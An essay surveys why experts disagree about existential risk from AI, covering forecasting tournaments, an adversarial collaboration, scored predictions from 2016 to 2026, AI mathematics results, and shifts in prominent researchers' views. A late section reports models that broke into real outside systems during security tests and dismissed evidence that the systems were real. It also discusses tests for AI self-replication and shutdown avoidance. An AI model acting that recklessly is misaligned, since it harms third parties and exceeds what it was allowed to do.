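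According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that experts would contribute their knowledge, superforecasters would contribute their skill at prediction, and the two groups would converge. The table shows the median probabilities they gave for disasters caused by AI before 2100. A "catastrophe" here could leave most of humanity alive.

| Caused by AI before 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
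|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI. The two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, which makes the gap harder to explain. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months neither group had changed the other's views much.

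Critics did not think the tournament had been a fair test. Scott Alexander, the blogger who had attended Asilomar, pointed out that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to discuss a dozen other subjects at the same time. Peter McCluskey, a participant, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted to having been unprepared for the debate. After spending so long on LessWrong, a forum where people take AI risk seriously, McCluskey had forgotten that smart people might think recent progress was mostly hype.

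### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and only one topic. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought it a serious possibility.

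The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. To find them, the organisers began with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project and is associated with effective altruism, and then searched more widely.

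Over eight weeks, the participants argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant, in which both had to summarise the opposing view. Moderators attended most calls and stepped in when forum discussions became hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

They were forecasting extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Under this definition, a disaster that killed 90 percent of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

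| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the sceptics hardly moved, and their mean fell while their median rose. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously than they expected after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to their opponents. Only one clearly mentioned a factual point about the risk, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

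The concerned participants also disagreed with one another. By the end, the least worried of them was much closer to the sceptics than to the group's most worried member.

Opponents in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports that about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations described a change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said the answer was complicated. The AI project was further limited because no experiment in 2023 could show what would happen by 2100.

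### Did they misunderstand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides had not engaged properly or understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and both groups could describe their opponents' case roughly as the opponents did.

The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is very difficult, and that the case for danger relied on theory without real examples. The concerned group said that AI was improving quickly, that nobody knew how to solve alignment, and that companies had strong incentives to be careless. One concerned participant reversed the sceptics' main argument, saying that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

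The choice between these two starting points can greatly change the estimated risk. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of extinction is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2 percent. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90 percent chance, the chance of survival is about 59 percent and the chance of extinction about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can reason in the same way and end up as far apart as the two groups did. The calculation can't be used to determine which list of five steps is accurate.

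The way the organisers chose the sceptics weakens the evidence against misunderstanding as a cause of the disagreement. They picked people whose forecasts had stayed below 1 percent in the tournament after months of discussion, which excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. Most of the concerned group had probably also known the sceptics' objections for years. The project therefore shows that some well-informed people remain far apart, but not that explanation has little effect on people new to the subject.

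People may also be able to repeat an argument without understanding it. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them, although seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with their opponents in general.

### Could events before 2030 settle it?

The next possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen soon. If so, some of their disagreement should disappear as events prove one side right. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. They made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in more depth.

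One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points apart. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the pair should expect learning the answer to narrow this gap to 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5 percent.

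The next table uses simpler numbers to show where such a figure comes from. The concerned participant puts the chance that testers will find these abilities at 40 percent, while the sceptic puts it at 20 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe (all numbers invented) | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 24% | 30% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3% | 0.5% |
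| Gap in percentage points | 23 | 27 | 19.5 |

Each person's present estimate must be the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely that person thinks each result is. For the concerned participant, 40 percent of 30 plus 60 percent of 20 is 24. Someone who gives the discovery a 30 percent chance, halfway between the two participants' figures, would expect a gap of 30 percent of 27 plus 70 percent of 19.5, or 21.75 points, which is about 5 percent less than 23.

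In this example, the gap narrows if testers find nothing, because the concerned participant becomes less worried and the sceptic was not very worried to begin with. If testers do find the abilities, both become more worried, but the gap grows. The two expect the gap to narrow on average only because they gave the discovery different chances. If they had given it the same chance, they would expect the gap to stay at 23 points on average.

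A single event could still have a large effect even if the expected change is small. The institute multiplied each possible change by its probability, so a shocking but unlikely discovery counted for little. It also did not ask how people would react to several surprises together. But the sceptics' low initial estimates limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance cannot consistently think there is more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising that estimate to 1 percent, because a one-in-ten chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to the average.

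The two groups would also learn from different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or an AI actually trying to gain power in a harmful way. The sceptics distrusted the theory but said they would take a demonstration seriously. Finding out the much-discussed economic effects of AI over the next few years would do little to resolve the disagreement.

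Both groups expected to learn a lot from seeing whether people they respected had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal important new information. It could also mean that people follow their friends, and the project could not separate the two explanations.

### How fast will the world change?

The third explanation, that the groups expected different things in the long run, had much stronger support. But both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent.

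The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics thought that even very clever machines might lack physical abilities, and that some tasks would still need people for a long time. The groups also disagreed about how often machines would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for machines to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

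Most of these sceptics expected human-level AI within the lifetimes of children alive today, but still thought extinction by 2100 very unlikely. So they were not making Ng's argument that such AI is too distant to worry about. Their views can't explain why someone who expects AGI in 300 years is unconcerned, and the project included no group of AI researchers who held that position.

The definition of catastrophe explains some, but not most, of the gap. When the organisers asked about the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic's answer rose to 1 percent and the median concerned participant's to 32 percent. A large gap remained, so the two groups were not mainly disagreeing about whether a few people in remote places would survive.

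The groups were closest when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median concerned participant gave a 40 percent chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median sceptic gave 30 percent. The question covered both a longer period and more outcomes, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the sceptics expected the same disaster later. Some may have expected a fall in well-being rather than extinction. Thousand-year forecasts also have no track record, and several participants emphasised how little confidence they had in theirs.

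The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about questions much broader than AI. The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, so they needed strong evidence to expect humanity to end within 77 years. The concerned group drew on the history of other species. Humans were more intelligent than the large mammals on most continents, and many of those mammals died out after humans arrived. People who find the comparison convincing will expect humanity to be in danger as soon as machines are much more capable than we are.

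The concerned participants were also more willing to rely on a chain of theoretical steps, while the sceptics thought such chains were a bad way to forecast. The sceptics were right that each step can introduce an error. But Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction was also theoretical at first, and waiting for a demonstration would have been a poor way to prepare for the bomb.

Rosenberg and colleagues inferred these worldviews from what people wrote and said, so they cannot show that a worldview caused anybody's forecast. Someone might already have believed for other reasons that AI was dangerous, and then found the comparison with extinct mammals persuasive. The researchers suggest repeating the project on a different subject to see whether the same people trust long arguments there too.

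### Is it a dispute about values?

Several sceptics said they were worried about AI, even though their forecasts were low. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as they would to a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. People on both sides seemed to care about the same risk but disagree about how likely it was.

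Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, definitions and values, which let them compare guests who had never met. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed about what AI could currently do, and both thought extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expected a long contest between attacks and defences, in which people would fix their mistakes. Yampolskiy thought one mistake could be final, so safety would require enormously complicated software to run without a single error for a century or more.

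Researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82 percent contradicted each other. The figure was only 37 percent for jobs, where an optimist and a pessimist can often both be right. People disagreed about extinction mainly because their forecasts and their beliefs about causes differed.

The number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same conclusion appears in many of them. The method could also miss disagreements about values, the type of premise guests most often left unstated. Three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise that the software had to fill in. It is also unsurprising that people answered with forecasts, because whether AI will cause extinction is a question about the future. A debate about whether to spend money on reducing that danger or on fixing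 biased software would probably have revealed more about their values.

Differences in values were much easier to find in interviews about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes them, described research in which the companions reduced loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was something people should want, a question that more data on loneliness would not settle.

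## How have the positions of 2017 fared?

If people disagree about AI mainly because they expect different things to happen, later events should settle part of the argument. Musk and Zuckerberg quarrelled more than nine years ago, and some forecasts from that period have now reached their target dates.

### Thirty-two tasks

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to predict when human-level machines would arrive and when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, each described precisely enough to check later. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. At least 24 researchers considered each task. For six of the tasks, the table gives the date by which their combined forecast put the chance of feasibility at 50 percent.

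| Task | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | Done by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | Early 2022 | Robots' hands still too slow in January 2026 |
| Beat the best players of the computer game StarCraft 2 | Mid-2022 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Done by February 2023 |
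| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | Done by November 2025 |
| Routinely produce publishable mathematics without help | 2059 | Largely done in 2026 |

The verdicts for February 2023 come from Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, who assessed all 32 tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. The totals were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI had improved faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

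Some of the verdicts are debatable. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had outranked 99.8 percent of active StarCraft 2 players in 2019, but the survey question was about beating the best. No AI system had beaten the best human players at Angry Birds either, which researchers had expected within three years, though perhaps no leading laboratory tried very hard. Levermore could count only what laboratories had made public, but the question was about what they could have done.

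Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away, or if they had expected AI to progress one and a half times as fast, so he thought they had been fairly accurate.

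That is a little generous, because someone who had given all 32 tasks the same 31 percent chance would also have scored 0.21 without knowing which tasks were more likely to be achieved. But that person would have had to guess the right number of achieved tasks, and Levermore rounded probabilities down, which counted against the researchers.

He took the result as a slight reason to distrust anyone whose dates differed from the experts' by more than a factor of one and a half. This was bad advice for mathematics. The researchers had expected it to take 34 years for a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, but it took less than ten. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam.

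### The year of mathematics

The forecast for mathematical research was even less accurate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a language model solved a fairly well-known open problem for the first time in May 2026. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, an event mathematicians now call "The Drop".

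Then, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

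A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the Riemann hypothesis and not a similar-looking statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic. People do not yet understand the proof well. Williams reports that it is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

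The 2016 survey described a machine that would work "routinely and autonomously" and also think up the theorems. Seven hundred results in one month is routine. But Bernhard Riemann thought up the hypothesis, and Alpöge worked with Claude, so under a strict reading the task could be considered incomplete. Even so, a forecast of 2059 now looks at least a generation too late.

People with much more recent information were also surprised. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. The typical expert in Murphy and colleagues' 2025 survey thought AI would probably solve or help to solve one by 2040, but few can have expected two within about a year.

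AI may have progressed so fast in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. A program can try millions of arguments and learn which of them work, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself. A folded shirt, or a plan for looking after a frail person, is harder to check. If this explanation is right, progress in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon machines will do work that can only be tested in the physical world.

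### What the tournament's forecasters missed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides a second check, with forecasts made five years after the 2017 debate. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

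| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised by all four results, and in the same direction. The experts did better, though they too had given each result less than an even chance. A single unlikely result would not prove a forecaster wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen.

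The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines to be removing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But for these forecasts of a few years ahead, the typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Trusting trends can still go badly wrong, as Brooks warned in 2017 and his iPod example shows.

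Superforecasters had thought extinction from AI much less likely than the AI experts did, and they also underestimated AI progress more. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with the most accurate short-run forecasts were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than those with the least accurate.

This is a useful warning but not a very strong test, because the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and bioweapons as well as AI. Someone who foresaw the olympiad medal could still have scored badly. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

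### Brooks marks his own work

Few participants in the 2017 debate have made their views as easy to check as Brooks has. On 1 January 2018, a few months after his essay on the seven deadly sins, he published a long list of predictions, with dates, about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Brooks (2026) concluded in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his 2018 predictions had "held up pretty well", and that where he was wrong he had usually been too optimistic. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more before their dates had passed, which left 19 open. He found that six were right. The seventh, that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was too optimistic.

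Most predictions on the list take the form "no earlier than". For instance, Brooks wrote that before 2028 no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. In 2026 he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of these tasks, and none that could reliably carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door. He had expected both kinds of robot to take at least ten years of work, and now says they will take much longer.

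Brooks has a perfect record on robots, although someone who had written "not before 2100" beside every item would have one too. He chose his dates to contradict people who were promising these machines within a few years, and his robot forecasts have clearly been better than theirs. They have also been better than those of the researchers who thought a machine would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by 2022. In January 2026 he described the grasping in humanoid companies' own videos as "painfully slow".

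His marking of another prediction is more questionable. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By 2025, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, was running what looks like such a service in five major cities. Brooks does not count it as truly driverless because people still help the cars. For example, remote staff tell a car what to do when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open.

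Brooks has a point, because the cars do rely on remote human help. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, cars stopped at dark traffic lights and requested human confirmation, the requests piled up, and the waiting cars helped to block the streets. Still, a passenger in a car with nobody in the driver's seat would be surprised to hear that the prediction still holds. The original wording did not say how much remote help was allowed, and Brooks is judging his own forecast.

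He also credits himself with predicting that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea what it would be and was lucky with the date. But he explains in the same scorecard that these models are built on deep networks, with many more layers, so they are better described as the next stage of deep learning, which he had thought of in 2017 as an isolated success.

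The list had no entry for mathematics or for writing software, the fields in which AI has since advanced fastest. His good record is therefore evidence that he understands how slowly machines come into use in homes and on streets, but it is weak evidence about how quickly they can improve at work done entirely on a computer.

### What speed settles

Progress since 2017 has been much faster than most participants expected in language, programming and mathematics, and slower than many expected in robotics. The faster progress counts most against those who were confident that human-level AI was extremely remote. Ng had based his doubts partly on the fact that translation programs needed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. That is still true, and Brooks lists the enormous number of training examples among the problems of today's models. But Ng's inference from it failed, because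 engineers made a lot of progress by training models on even more text.

The doubters were right about the near term. None of the 80 senior researchers in Etzioni's poll of March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and it did not arrive in that time. The survey of the same year put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10 percent, so its failure to arrive was the likely outcome. The record counts against "not for centuries", but it does not establish that machines will soon do everything people can.

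The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles much less about danger. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* contains a story in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing material to do so. The actual proof caused no such disaster, but that does not refute Bostrom, because his story was about a machine with enormous power and a single fixed goal. Alpöge used a model that people could switch off, and the proof did not require a machine of the kind Bostrom described.

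Yudkowsky interpreted the proof in the opposite way. He called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams thinks Yudkowsky could be right, but also that the models' ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so they might still struggle with a task like planning a wedding.

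That is Brooks's distinction between performance and competence, applied to a far more impressive performance. It also fits Yudkowsky's 2017 prediction that every sign of approaching AGI would be open to dispute. There is still no agreement on what danger, if any, to infer even from a result that he regards as a warning sign named in advance.

### Evidence about danger

In 2017 the case for danger relied on theory and small examples, such as the evolved circuit that became a radio. There are now larger examples. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they dismissed evidence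 that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Both sides of the 2017 debate can find support in these cases. Russell had warned that a machine pursuing a goal would do damage its designers had not thought to rule out, and these machines did, without needing hatred or an instinct for survival. LeCun had answered that people would notice such faults and correct them, and in these cases people did notice. Brooks had predicted that less capable machines would cause trouble long before any superintelligence appeared, which is roughly what happened.

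The incidents do not test the claim on which Russell and LeCun differed most, that a very capable machine would resist correction. Neither reckless behavior nor the absence of concealment shows whether a model would accept being stopped or fight back. The account also comes from the company that built the models, which has reasons to look both honest and safe.

In October 2026 an outside testing organisation, METR, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

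This is more reassuring about the models of mid-2026 than about their successors. If a machine is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it becomes less safe as it improves, unless the safeguards improve too. METR did not find that the safeguards would fail to improve. A sceptic can still say that engineers will have better methods by the time they need them, and a worried researcher can answer that the past year's progress leaves them little time, but neither can prove their case from these documents.

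### Three prize-winners

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. They had similar training and have watched the same systems develop, so comparing their later views is a small natural experiment.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told *The New York Times* that he had changed his mind about how soon machines might become more intelligent than people. He gave two main reasons. The first was that language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly a hundred trillion in a human brain, yet held far more knowledge than any one person, so he suspected they had a better way of learning. The second was that digital machines can share what they learn. A thousand copies of one model can each train on different data and then combine the results, while people have to teach each other slowly, in words.

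Bengio's change was smaller, because he had already said in 2019 that it was not too early to work on the problem. In March 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause, and in July he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought decades or even centuries away, might be much closer. ChatGPT had surprised him, and he was troubled by how long it might take to learn to control such machines and to agree on rules for them. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer kinds of AI.

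LeCun also came to expect human-level AI much sooner than he had when he spoke to Ford in 2018. In October 2024 he wrote on the social network X that it would take "several years if not a decade", though it could well take much longer. The same month he told *The Wall Street Journal* that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S."

| | Earlier view of human-level AI | Later view | More worried about catastrophe? |
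|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Not before 2070 (2015) | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Yes |
| Bengio | Decades or centuries | 5 to 20 years (2023) | Yes |
| LeCun | 50 or 100 years (2018) | Perhaps a decade or less (2024) | No |

All three moved their predicted dates much earlier, but LeCun did not become more afraid. He thinks that language models are a dead end, and that the machines that replace them will have goals and limits built in by their designers. If he is right, the earlier arrival of those machines is good news. The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 had found a similar pattern among researchers in general.

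### Where the others went

Hassabis took a middle position in 2017. In May 2023 he, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He has continued to build AI. According to *The Free Press Journal*, by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, and said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

Russell has changed his position least among those who were worried. He signed the 2023 letter, and in October 2025 he supported a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Hinton and Bengio also signed the 2025 call.

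Musk also signed the 2023 letter, and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Many people saw this as hypocrisy, though it fits what he told the governors in 2017, that no company would slow down by itself because its competitors would not. Zuckerberg, who had complained about doomsday scenarios, changed his public position more. In July 2025 he published a letter declaring that superintelligence was "now in sight". Most of it was about the benefits, but he accepted that such machines would raise "novel safety concerns".

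In October 2023, Ng still did not share the fear that AI could cause human extinction. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies were encouraging this fear to obtain rules that would hurt their open-source competitors. Etzioni continued to work on existing harms, and in 2024 he started TrueMedia.org, a non-profit that helped journalists detect political deepfakes.

Brooks remains sceptical of the hype. He now worries that language models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true, and he thinks companies therefore have to surround them with other software to control them. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote in January 2026. "Boxing things in does." He wants to guard against invented legal precedents, not a machine that tries to escape. But he and the people who fear superintelligence now agree that nobody should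 release a language model exactly as it comes out of training.

### Why did some people move?

New evidence explains the changes in predicted dates quite well. Hinton and Bengio both said that language models had surprised them, and LeCun and Hassabis, who disagree about almost everything else, also brought their dates forward. The evidence explains the changes in worry less well, because the same systems frightened Hinton and not LeCun. Their earlier beliefs about control probably mattered more. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control machines more intelligent than themselves, so he had reason to worry once he thought such machines were coming soon. LeCun had never shared that doubt, so a shorter timetable gave him no reason to worry.

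Employers explain surprisingly little of the disagreement. Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks, which suggests that the job had affected what he said in public, but he had changed his mind while he still worked there. LeCun left Meta (formerly Facebook) at the end of 2025 to start his own company. He had dismissed the danger for years before that, so it is hard to tell whether Meta shaped his opinion or hired someone who already held it. Musk and Zuckerberg both own large stakes in companies that build AI, but Musk has spent a decade warning about it while Zuckerberg has mostly reassured people.

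Researchers' careers and feelings about their work may also affect what they believe and say. Hinton was 75 when he resigned and had no career left to protect. A younger researcher with the same doubts would have had more to lose, and might have kept quiet or talked themselves out of those doubts. Bengio has said that he found it hard to face the possibility that his life's work could do great harm. Some researchers may resist the idea because it is painful, but others may embrace it because it makes their work seem important.

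These cases are weak evidence. They involve about ten men, whom journalists made famous partly for their strong opinions, and their statements come from different years. Journalists also report when a professor changes his mind, but not when thousands of others keep the same view. With only three prize-winners, any difference between the one who stayed calm and the two who did not will seem to explain their disagreement, including his employer, his temperament or the kind of AI he was trying to build. The interviews and surveys of ordinary researchers are a better guide to why people disagree.
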